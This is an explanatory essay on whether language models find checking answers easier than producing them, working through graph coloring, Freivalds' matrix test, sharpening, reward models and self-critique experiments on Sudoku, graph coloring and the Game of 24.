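Graph coloring means coloring a set of points so that no two connected points share a color. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) gives an example with 14 points, 17 connections and three colors. Checking a coloring takes 17 comparisons, one between the two ends of each connection. GPT-4's printed answer fails two of them, because points 1 and 13 share a color and so do points 9 and 11. Finding a valid coloring takes more work, even in a puzzle this small. There are 3^14, or about 4.8 million, possible colorings, though a sensible search needs to try far fewer.

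A valid coloring with three colors doesn't prove that three is the smallest number that will work, because that would require every coloring with two colors to fail. In this graph, that happens to be easy to prove, because points 0, 9 and 11 are all connected to one another and so need three different colors.

Often there is no such easy proof. Take a ring of five points and add a sixth point connected to all of them. The ring needs three colors because it has an odd number of points, and the sixth point needs a fourth. Yet no four of the six points are all connected to one another, so no such group can serve as the proof. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that exists for every graph needing more than three colors and stays short for large graphs, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

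Changing the question can therefore greatly change how hard an answer is to check. Checking whether a coloring breaks a rule, or whether a plan reaches the goal, is in the easy class. Checking whether a coloring uses the fewest possible colors, or whether a plan is the shortest, is not known to be in that class in general. An answer of "no solution exists" is hard to check for the same reason.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati asked GPT-4 to judge whether each coloring was correct and whether it was optimal. Their prompt stated the smallest possible number of colors, so the model could judge optimality just by counting the colors used, even though that question looks harder than checking correctness. GPT-4 still flagged only about a tenth of the colorings that used one color too many, and computational complexity can't explain that failure.

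### A shortcut for checking a matrix product

Lu and colleagues write that checking a matrix product "offers no such shortcut". In fact there has been one since the 1970s, a randomized test named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Write [[1, 2], [3, 4]] for the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and suppose a model has produced the following product:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

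The test asks whether C equals A times B without multiplying A by B. It picks a short list of numbers r, here (1, 1), and works out two things:

- Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and then A(Br) = (1×11 + 2×15, 3×11 + 4×15) = (41, 93)
- Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 50) = (41, 93)

If C is right, the two results agree for every choice of r, and they agree here. If the model had written 23 instead of 22, Cr would have been (42, 93), and the mismatch would have revealed the mistake.

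However, two mistakes can cancel. If the first row of C were 20, 21, it would still add up to 41. Using r = (1, 0) reveals the error, because A(Br) is then (19, 43) and Cr is (20, 43). The test therefore draws r at random, with each entry 0 or 1. Suppose C has a wrong entry in some column, and every entry of r is fixed except the one for that column. Switching that entry from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between A(Br) and Cr in the affected row by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. The test never rejects a correct product, and each draw exposes a wrong one with a probability of at least one half, so 20 draws miss it less than once in a million times.

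For n-by-n matrices, each draw takes a number of operations proportional to n², while the school method of multiplication takes about n³. Faster methods exist, and researchers long conjectured that the best would come close to n², which would have left the test with almost no advantage on large matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the November 2026 proof that refuted this conjecture by showing that no method can use substantially fewer than about n^2.25 operations. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out a method that reaches that figure.

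So checking provably takes less computation than producing for the task that Lu and colleagues picked as their example of no shortcut, if a tiny chance of error is acceptable. The advantage for 3SAT is only conjectured, but it would be much larger. For Lu and colleagues' task, the ratio of n^2.25 to n² is only 10 when n is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

For matrices small enough for a language model to write out, how much work the test saves depends on how sure one wants to be. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices by the school method takes 12 additions and multiplications, and one draw of the test takes up to 10. For 10-by-10 matrices, the figures are 1,900 and 370. At that size, five draws take about as many operations as redoing the multiplication, and can still miss an error one time in 32. The fixed choice of all ones is more efficient if the model's typical error is a single wrong entry,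 because it always catches those.

A shortcut also helps only if the model uses it. If a model checks a product by multiplying the matrices again, it does the same work with the same opportunities for error, so we would expect a low verifier gain. Lu and colleagues' result may therefore reflect how their models checked rather than the task itself. Putting the steps of Freivalds' test in the verifier's prompt would be a simple way to find out.

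### Does a language model compute at all?

These arguments all count the steps in a procedure, but a model might not be following one. Stechly and colleagues argue that complexity should be largely irrelevant if a model works by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data. If so, a model could solve a very hard problem whose answer is widely published, yet fail a trivial check of a kind that is rare in its training data.

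In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 finished expressions and asked for the value of each and whether it was correct, with no room for working. When they changed one operation in a correct expression, GPT-4 rejected the result 92.1% of the time but gave its true value only 47.5% of the time. Many of the rejections were right by luck, since any wrong value other than 24 leads to the same verdict. With random expressions, GPT-4 found the true value 60.3% of the time when asked only for the value, and 48.8% when the prompt also mentioned the target of 24 and asked for a verdict. The arithmetic was the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain the gap.

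The reply is that these prompts gave the model no chance to work through the check. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that must give its verdict at once has to fit the whole check into very few tokens. If it writes the check out instead, each line requires only a small step, such as looking up two colors and comparing them. Even a model that relies on recall could get these steps right, because they are short and familiar, and a long enough series of them amounts to carrying out the procedure.

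If that is right, the number of steps matters again, because the model can make a mistake at each one. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, independently, and never notices. It would get through 17 comparisons without a mistake 84% of the time, but through a search of 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 tries. Checking would then be easier than producing because it takes fewer steps, which is roughly the reason complexity theorists would give.

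In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step when checking answers to the Game of 24. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 87.0% to 98.8%. It accepted 0.2% of wrong expressions instead of 10.4%, and rejected 4.3% of right ones instead of 20.7%. When GPT-4 both proposed and checked answers, it solved 32 of 100 puzzles instead of 3. With a sound verifier that gave feedback, it solved 38. The step-by-step checks used 17 times as many output tokens. Writing out the steps may not explain the whole improvement, because the new prompt also listed the four numbers and told GPT-4 that a solution existed. Even so, such accurate verdicts are easier to explain if the model was working through the arithmetic than if it was only retrieving.

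On graph coloring, though, a step-by-step prompt raised accuracy only from 72.4% to 77.6%, and rejecting every coloring would have scored 76.4%. Stechly and colleagues point out that this check is just as simple and linear, so writing it out ought to have helped. But it is also longer, since the graphs had 24 connections on average. GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct colorings, and an error rate of just under 4% per connection would be enough to cause that. The result is therefore consistent with a model that follows the procedure but makes occasional errors, and also with one that doesn't follow it at all.

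Varying the length of the check would help distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4 was making independent errors at that rate, it should wrongly reject about 37% of correct colorings with 12 connections and 84% of those with 48. If it was retrieving, we have no reason to expect this pattern, and familiarity should affect its errors more than length does.

Renaming the objects in a problem directly tests whether a model relies on familiar wording to check an answer, because a checking procedure works the same whatever the objects are called. GPT-4 rejected nearly all valid plans in a block-stacking task with disguised wording, but far fewer in the ordinary version. An experimenter could also alter one line of a model's written-out check and let the model continue from there. If the verdict depends on the written steps, changing a comparison from "different" to "same" should often change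 the verdict.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones write far longer checks. Stav and colleagues saw a large gain when Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers to logical formulas. The complexity argument predicts such a gain for a model that can carry out the checking procedure, since a certificate is easy to check on that kind of task. The evidence would be stronger if the gain survived a change of wording and shrank steadily as the formulas grew.

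## How can one network recognize an answer that it could not produce?

When a model checks its own work, the same weights (the numbers learned in training) produce the answer and then judge it. No new information enters between the two steps, so it is odd that the judgment can improve anything. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing data can lose information but never add any. A model that trains on its own filtered answers therefore cannot gain information it did not already contain.

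A network can have information without being able to use it. The rules and given digits of a Sudoku determine its solution, but someone who knows both still has to work it out. Similarly, a model's weights may contain enough information to identify a right answer without making the model likely to write it. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this information is easier to use when the model is given a candidate answer, and different reasons apply to different kinds of task.

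### A finished answer in the prompt

The verifier has a candidate answer in its prompt and usually has to choose between only a few tokens. Davidson and colleagues point out that the generator, by contrast, has to draw a whole sequence from the full vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token answers.

But a yes-or-no verdict can take a lot of work, as with "Does White win from this chess position?" A candidate answer helps when it saves the verifier a search, as a finished graph coloring does. A bare "15" as the answer to a long word problem saves almost no work, because the verifier has to solve the problem again to judge it.

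*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes another difference: a generator has to divide its probability among all the right answers, while a verifier judges each one alone. For example, there are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. If asked for one, a perfect generator that chose evenly among them would write each one only 0.6% of the time, while a perfect verifier would accept any of them. Dividing the probability doesn't make the generator less accurate, but a model may rarely write a particular answer that it would readily accept.

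### Errors that add up

In a long solution, each step builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake usually makes the rest wrong. A verifier can check, one step at a time, whether each step follows from what comes before it.

The verifier's errors add up too, but they do less damage. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1% of good steps and catches 80% of bad ones, with each step judged independently. It will then accept a correct 50-step solution 61% of the time, and a 50-step solution with one bad step 12% of the time. The ratio between these rates stays at about 5 however long the solution is, because each extra good step lowers both rates by the same factor. Longer solutions reduce a generator's accuracy, but they mainly increase the number of attempts a verifier of this kind needs before it accepts one.

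The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors in checking are independent of errors in solving. A model that misread the problem while solving it may misread it again while checking, and would then catch far fewer than 80% of the bad steps.

In an appendix to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the argument more formal by modeling reasoning as finding a path through a network of points. Each point is a stage of the reasoning, each arrow is a valid inference, and a solution is a path from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose A is the premises, F is the conclusion, and the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. Checking the path A, C, E, F takes three look-ups, which can all happen at once. Finding the path means choosing between B and C at the start, and nothing about the arrow to B shows that it leads to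 a dead end at D. In a large network, the right choice can depend on arrows many steps away.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of successive operations for each token. Complexity theorists use a class called TC0 to describe what such shallow computations can do. Checking a path through a directed graph is in TC0. Deciding whether a path exists is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and most theorists believe that TC0 does not contain all of NL. If they are right, a single pass through a transformer's layers is enough to check a path but not, in general, to find one.

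The argument makes three assumptions:

- **The model works in a single pass.** A model that writes out its search, listing the points it can reach from A, then the points it can reach from those, can find the path. Checking is then shorter than producing, but no longer different in kind.
- **The model knows the arrows.** It must read them from the prompt or remember them without mistakes.
- **The candidate includes every step.** If it says only that F follows from A, the verifier has to find a path itself and the advantage disappears.

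Feng and colleagues' experiments don't test the argument, because their verifiers scored whole answers by probability instead of checking steps.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, come closer to a test. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point of a graph exactly once. They trained Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on pairs of routes in which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. The model's score for a route was

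score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a positive constant. On new graphs, the Hamiltonian cycle got the higher score in 99.3% of pairs. Yet when the same network had to generate cycles, it didn't produce a single correct one, even for the graphs it had trained on.

Razin and colleagues also proved that, in general, a network can recognize answers that it almost never produces. Suppose training doubles the probability of every right route and slightly lowers the probability of every wrong one. Every right route now scores higher than every wrong one, so the network can tell them apart perfectly. But if it used to write a right route once in a billion tries, it now does so only twice in a billion. The training pairs in the experiment came with labels, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a model learns to check answers from ordinary pretraining.

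### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues study a simpler kind of judgment, in which a model's score for an answer is the probability that the model would write it. Computing this probability for a given answer takes one pass, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each of those answers has a 20% probability. After B, one continuation has a 90% probability, so that answer has a 36% probability overall. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces one of the 20% answers. Sampling five answers and keeping the most probable one finds the 36% answer 89% of the time.

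Sharpening means training a model to favor the answers that it already scores highest. Let y*(x) be the most probable answer to a prompt x under the original model. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, for at least a share 1 − ε of prompts,

probability of y*(x) under the new model ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model writes the original model's highest-scoring answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

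For this to work by sampling, the original model must write its favorite answer often enough for the answer to turn up. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

coverage coefficient = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of y*(x) under the original model)

In the example with A and B, the coefficient is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A low value is good because, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and reads off their probabilities provably needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to the coefficient. The coefficient is an average over prompts, so a few hard prompts can dominate it. If the favorite answer has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, the coefficient is the average of 2 and 1,000, which is 501. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid this growth in samples for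 some classes of model.

A model's most probable answer isn't necessarily right. To test whether right answers are more probable than wrong ones, Huang, Block and colleagues drew up to 50 answers per question from each of several models, on tasks that included mathematics, logic and science. Right answers tended to be more probable in every combination of model and task. Choosing the most probable of the drawn answers was always more accurate than drawing a single answer at random, but it wasn't always more accurate than generating one answer at temperature zero, which also favors probable text and takes less computation.

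They then trained two models on the chosen answers. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on its original temperature-zero accuracy by 19% on MATH but by only 2% on GSM8K, in relative terms. These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers picked combinations of model and dataset in which choosing by probability had already worked well, and they reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

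Drawing more answers and picking the most probable one sometimes lowered accuracy. Each extra token can only reduce an answer's probability, so the most probable answers tend to be short. On GSM8K, this method favored GPT-3.5 answers that left out the reasoning the model needed to solve the problem.

Sharpening can improve a model without anything we would normally call checking. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and four different wrong answers 15% of the time each, full sharpening raises its accuracy to 100%. But if it gives the right answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 50%, full sharpening lowers its accuracy to zero. A verifier that worked through the problem could still pick the right answer in the second case. Questions on which a model's most common answer is wrong are therefore a good way to tell checking from sharpening. Huang, Block and colleagues did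 not test written verdicts, so their experiments don't show how much such verdicts add.

### A simpler function to learn

Checking may also be easier to learn than producing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain a puzzle about training on human preferences. Given pairs of texts in which people preferred one, developers can train a generator directly to favor the preferred texts. They can also first train a reward model, a verifier that scores texts, and then train the generator on the reward model's rankings of newly sampled texts. The second method adds no human data, and Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods give the same result under idealized conditions. In practice, though, the second usually works better.

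The researchers compared the two routes on a summarization task with Pythia models, using the same data, starting checkpoint and training algorithm for both. For the longer route, the generator wrote 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred these summaries, and the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers cut the preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the newly sampled summaries made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the extra samples explain the advantage.

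One explanation is that judging a summary takes a simpler function than writing one, and that neural networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples. The reward model then narrows the search to generators that do well by a simple standard. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the generator picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, and one larger than the generator did no better.

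Swamy and colleagues then tried to make judging a summary no easier than writing one. First they limited summaries to two words, which took hardly any planning to write. The reward model improved the directly trained generator by about one percentage point at most. Next they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A verifier would need the reference to judge by this measure, and a generator that had the reference could copy it. The reward model brought no improvement, though further direct training still helped a little, so the generator had not reached its limit.

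Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have evaluated summaries poorly because it had no access to the reference summaries.

Swamy and colleagues found that a network judges answers less accurately when its score comes from its own token probabilities than when it has a separate output for scores. They attributed this to the first kind of network having to learn the harder job of generating answers. Razin and colleagues also dispute this explanation, because the Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that such a network can judge well without learning to generate. They instead blame its dependence on exact wording. In their tests, it did worse than the network with a separate output on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics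 or code.

Training a model on one skill and then testing it on both gives more direct evidence about a shared set of weights. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematical problems or only to judge their own solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The judging test used solutions from another model, and the solving scores are averages over six benchmarks.

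| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training models only to judge answers made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve problems did. The largest model also used only about a quarter as many tokens when trained to judge as when trained to solve. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. The results for the two smaller models support this. In the largest, though, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge, so the conclusion may not hold for bigger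 models.

### The Generative AI Paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) argued that checking an answer is usually harder for a model than producing one. They proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues suggested that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that.

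"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing answers and at choosing the right answer from a list. At least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing on 10 of the datasets, and both models did on 7. GPT-4 also chose less reliably when the wrong answers were harder to spot. It picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were clearly wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

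But this paradox is about how models compare with people, so it doesn't require a model to be worse at choosing than at producing. In the image tests, models were more accurate at choosing than at producing, and West and colleagues still counted the result as support because people were better than the models at choosing.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, compared models with themselves, using 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly but judged only 80% of other models' answers correctly. GPT-3.5 also did worse at judging, with 79% and 62%, while PaLM-2, a Google model, did better at it, with 66% and 70%. These comparisons have the base-rate problem that makes two accuracies hard to compare. Oh and colleagues' counts for questions that the judging model had itself answered correctly give a different picture:

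| Judging model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 68% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 84% |

GPT-4 was by far the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it had seemed worse at judging than at answering. PaLM-2 had seemed better at judging, but it accepted nearly every answer.

More recent models still contradict themselves on some tasks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property, then asked each model whether its own output had it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked to give a valid example of a concept. Agreement was much lower when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, and Gemini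 2.5 Pro scored 0.71.

As in the earlier consistency tests, a low score doesn't show whether the model failed at producing or checking, so it isn't evidence that checking is the weaker skill. The *Hard2Verify* results on proof steps suggest that checking is the stronger one. High agreement can come from a model approving its own errors. In a medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more physician-confirmed mistakes.

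## Why did checking help on Sudoku and fail on graph coloring?

A 4-by-4 Sudoku is a graph coloring problem. It has 16 cells, and two cells conflict if they share a row, a column or a 2-by-2 quadrant. Each cell conflicts with seven others, which makes 16 × 7 / 2 = 56 conflicting pairs. A few cells are already filled in, and solving the puzzle means giving each remaining cell one of four "colors", the digits 1 to 4, so that no conflicting pair matches.

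The best-known experiments on the two puzzles had opposite results. One large model nearly tripled its accuracy on Sudoku by filtering its own answers, while GPT-4's accuracy on graph coloring fell almost to zero when it criticized its own answers. The experiments also used different models and prompts and applied the models' verdicts differently, which explains much of the contrast.

### Only a few large models gained on Sudoku

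Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles of this size, each with a single solution. The models wrote out their reasoning when solving and when checking, and a filter kept the grids that the model judged correct. The table shows some results, with accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62 | +0.04 |
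| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82 | +16.99 |
| Qwen-2 72B, instruction-tuned | 8.15 | +22.97 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02 | +1.23 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68 | +5.50 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.48 | −1.75 |

Qwen-2 72B improved from 8.8% to 25.8% on Sudoku, a much larger gain than any model made on school mathematics. The verifier didn't have to be especially good to produce this gain. If all the puzzles were equally hard, it could have accepted 28% of the wrong grids, as long as it also accepted every right one.

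The small models failed even though they produced right answers to select. Qwen-2 1.5B had an accuracy of 0.62%, and using its own verdicts to select answers raised that by 0.04 points. At 0.62%, it produced an average of about 0.8 right grids per puzzle in 128 attempts. If these were spread evenly across the puzzles, about 55% of puzzles had at least one, and a sound verifier would have raised accuracy to that level.

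Skill at solving puzzles doesn't predict the gain from filtering either. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B solved almost the same share of puzzles, but filtering halved Llama-3's accuracy and quadrupled Llama-3.1's. Yi-1.5 34B solved more puzzles than both of them, and filtering still lowered its accuracy.

Song and colleagues suggest that models have probably seen many checked mathematical solutions in pretraining but few checked Sudoku grids, so a model needs more general reasoning ability to check a grid. They describe their analysis as mostly after the fact. The explanation fits the small models, which often gained on mathematics but not on Sudoku. However, it doesn't obviously explain why two similar Llama models had opposite results.

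### The self-critique loop

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 points and an average of 24 connections. A program turned each connection into a sentence, such as "Vertex 0 is connected to vertex 7", and asked for a coloring with the smallest number of colors that would work.

In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 then received the graph and its coloring in a separate prompt and judged whether the coloring was correct. If it accepted the coloring, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the program added the criticism to the history of earlier attempts and asked for a new coloring. After 15 rounds of criticism, the loop stopped and the last coloring counted as the answer, even though GPT-4 had not accepted it.

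| Procedure | Graphs colored correctly |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16% |
| Loop with GPT-4 as verifier | 1% |
| Loop with a sound verifier | nearly 40% |
| 15 separate answers, sound verifier picks | 40% |

The self-critique loop produced a correct coloring at some point in 40 of the 100 runs, about as many as with the sound verifier, but GPT-4 did not recognize any of the correct colorings. It accepted a coloring in only four runs, and all four colorings were wrong. The loop's one success was a run whose last coloring happened to be correct.

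Much of the drop in score came from the rule about which answer to return. If the loop had returned GPT-4's first coloring whenever GPT-4 accepted none, the four wrong acceptances could have replaced at most four correct answers, so the score would have been between 12% and 16%. Instead, the loop returned the last coloring in a long series, after GPT-4 had rejected any correct ones. False criticism may also have made the later colorings worse. When the researchers told GPT-4 that a randomly chosen valid connection was wrong, it made the requested change 94% of the time, as often as it did for real errors.

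In their 2024 paper, Stechly and colleagues report 2% for this loop instead of 1%, a difference of one graph in 100. The later paper also scores the last coloring when the attempts run out, whether or not GPT-4 accepted it, so a score this low isn't evidence that GPT-4 recognized any correct colorings.

### GPT-4's verdicts on 500 colorings

To test the verifier separately, Stechly and colleagues showed GPT-4 five colorings of each graph. One was right, one was the right coloring with a point recolored to match a neighbor, one used an extra color, one was random, and one came from GPT-4's own earlier attempts. Of the 500 colorings, 118 were right.

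| | Right colorings | Wrong colorings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 113 | 357 | 470 |
| Total | 118 | 382 | 500 |

GPT-4's verdicts would have been right more often if it had rejected every coloring. Only 5 of the 30 colorings it accepted were correct (17%), compared with 24% of all the colorings, so keeping only those it accepted would have lowered accuracy. Thirty colorings picked at random would have included about 7 correct ones, and the difference between 5 and 7 is well within chance, so the verdicts were about as useful as random ones.

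The question about optimality complicates this count. A hundred of the "wrong" colorings had no conflicts and were wrong only because they used too many colors. If GPT-4 was checking only for conflicts, it was reasonable to accept these. At best, all 25 false positives were of this kind, and GPT-4 never accepted a coloring with a conflict. But at least 218 of the 500 colorings had no conflict, and GPT-4 accepted at most 30 of them, or 14%. The ambiguity could therefore explain the poor precision, but not why GPT-4 rejected so many colorings that had no conflict.

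The prompt probably contributed to the rejections. If the coloring was correct, GPT-4 had to reply with only a fixed phrase, so it had to decide before writing out any of the check. The models in the Sudoku experiment could go through the grid row by row before deciding.

### Small errors over many connections

A simple model shows how a nearly reliable verifier can still reject most right answers. Suppose it checks each connection correctly with probability r, independently of the others. It accepts a right coloring only if it makes no mistake on any of the m connections, which has probability

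r^m

A coloring with one bad connection passes if the verifier misses that connection and makes no mistake on the others. The probability of this is (1 − r) × r^(m−1), so a correct coloring is r/(1 − r) times as likely to pass. The table gives the figures for 24 connections.

| Reliability r | Right coloring passes | Coloring with one bad connection passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79% | 0.8% | 99 |
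| 0.95 | 29% | 1.5% | 19 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.9% | 9 |

Even the verifier in the last row would make a good filter. If 16% of the colorings were correct and the rest had one bad connection, 63% of those it accepted would be correct. But in a loop that stops after 16 attempts and returns the last one, the same verifier would often reject a correct coloring, and the loop would then return a wrong one.

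GPT-4's immediate verdicts don't fit this model. It accepted 4.2% of correct colorings, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.88. A verifier with that reliability would accept a coloring with one bad connection only 0.6% of the time. Even if it also ignored extra colors, it would have accepted about six of the 382 wrong colorings. GPT-4 accepted 25, so it apparently wasn't carrying out a noisy version of the check.

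The verdicts that GPT-4 gave after thinking step by step fit better. According to the 2024 paper's appendix, it accepted 47 of the 118 right colorings and 41 of the 382 wrong ones, so its precision was 53%, more than twice the share of right colorings in the set. If GPT-4 checked connections with the matching reliability of 0.96 and ignored the number of colors, it would have accepted about 43 wrong colorings, about 40 of them with an extra color, which is close to the 41 observed. The match could be a coincidence, since the prompt did ask about the number of colors. But GPT-4 went from a useless filter to a fairly good one, even though its overall accuracy rose only slightly.

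Surprisingly, the loop with these better verdicts solved none of the 100 graphs. GPT-4's first coloring was right for about 16 of them. If it accepted 40% of right colorings, as in the separate test, it should have accepted about six of those 16 immediately, giving the loop a score of at least 6%. At that rate, a score of zero would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The loop must have differed somehow from the separate test, so the zero is weak evidence about how well GPT-4 can check a coloring when it writes out the steps.

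### Grids and lists of connections

The length of the check doesn't explain why checking worked better on Sudoku. The worked example in Song and colleagues' checking prompt has 19 steps: seven comparisons with the given digits and one look at each of the 12 rows, columns and quadrants. That isn't much shorter than checking 24 connections in a graph.

A wrong Sudoku grid gives the verifier more chances to find an error. Changing one digit in a valid grid breaks a row, a column and a quadrant at once, and a full 4x4 grid can never break exactly one of its 12 rows, columns and quadrants. If only one row had a repeated digit, all four columns would be valid, so each digit would appear four times in the grid. The other three rows would contain each digit three times in total, which leaves one of each for the last row, so that row would be valid too. The same argument works for columns and quadrants.

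If a verifier overlooks a broken group 20% of the time and its errors are independent, it would miss both of two broken groups only 4% of the time, and all three of three only 0.8% of the time. The exception is a valid grid that contradicts the given digits, where there may be only one error to find. In the worked example, as printed, three of the 16 cells are misread, but the verdict is still right because the grid breaks several other rules. In the coloring test, changing one point's color to match a neighbor's broke an average of 1.9 connections, and sometimes only one.

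The way the prompt presents the puzzle may matter more. In Sudoku, the positions of two cells determine whether they must hold different numbers, and this rule is the same in every puzzle. In a graph, any two points may be connected, so the model has to look up each connection in the prompt. In 72 of its 100 verdicts on correct colorings made by a program, GPT-4 named a connection that didn't exist, and in 29 it misstated a color. Typically it picked two points of the same color and claimed they were connected.

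This kind of mistake suggests that GPT-4 was checking in an inefficient order. The faster method is to go through the listed connections and compare the colors of the two points each one joins. The slower method is to start from pairs of points with the same color and look for a connection between them, which requires searching the whole list to be sure there isn't one. In Stechly and colleagues' printed example, the first method takes 17 comparisons, while the second takes 26 searches through a list of 17 connections. The prompt may have encouraged the second method by asking which points of the same color share a connection.

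Giving a model the same Sudoku puzzles as grids and as lists of 56 connections between numbered points would test how much the format matters. The answers, the rules and the number of possible mistakes would be identical. If the model checked the grids well and the lists badly, the graph coloring result would be weak evidence of how difficult coloring itself is.

An arbitrary list isn't an obstacle for every model. A logical formula is also a list of conditions that differs in every prompt, and in Stav and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved its answers to such formulas by 18 points. Haiku could write out its reasoning and is much newer than GPT-4, and either difference might explain its success.

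### A useful verifier in a losing loop

Self-critique failed for a different reason on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 5 of 100 puzzles directly and only 3 with self-critique, even though its verdicts were informative.

The separate test of GPT-4's verdicts used 4,100 expressions. The researchers wrote 1,000 right ones and 3,000 wrong ones, and GPT-4 produced the other 100. Stechly and colleagues report totals for the whole set and success rates for each kind of expression, so readers can work out by subtraction how GPT-4 judged its own.

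| Source of the expressions | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 791 of 1,000 (79%) | 295 of 3,000 (10%) |
| GPT-4 | 25 of 29 (86%) | 25 of 71 (35%) |

GPT-4 was more than three times as likely to accept its own wrong expressions as wrong expressions the researchers had made. At the rate it accepted its own, a loop that produced only wrong expressions would accept one and stop within five attempts 89% of the time. With a sound verifier, GPT-4 could keep trying for all 15 rounds.

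The checking prompt explains some of these false positives. As printed, it didn't list the given numbers, even though the verifier had to check that the expression used only those. For the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 proposed 6 / (1/4), which equals 24 but leaves out a 1. Without the list, a verifier can't detect the omission. The more successful step-by-step prompt did list the numbers.

Even the weaker verdicts should have helped. Accepting right expressions at about 2.5 times the rate of wrong ones would raise an accuracy of 5% to about 11% if GPT-4 made independent attempts and all the puzzles were equally hard. But puzzles vary in difficulty, which reduces the gain, and the attempts in the loop were not independent, because each new one followed a history of failures and criticism. The drop from five puzzles to three is small enough to be chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence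 that the loop failed to help than that it did harm.

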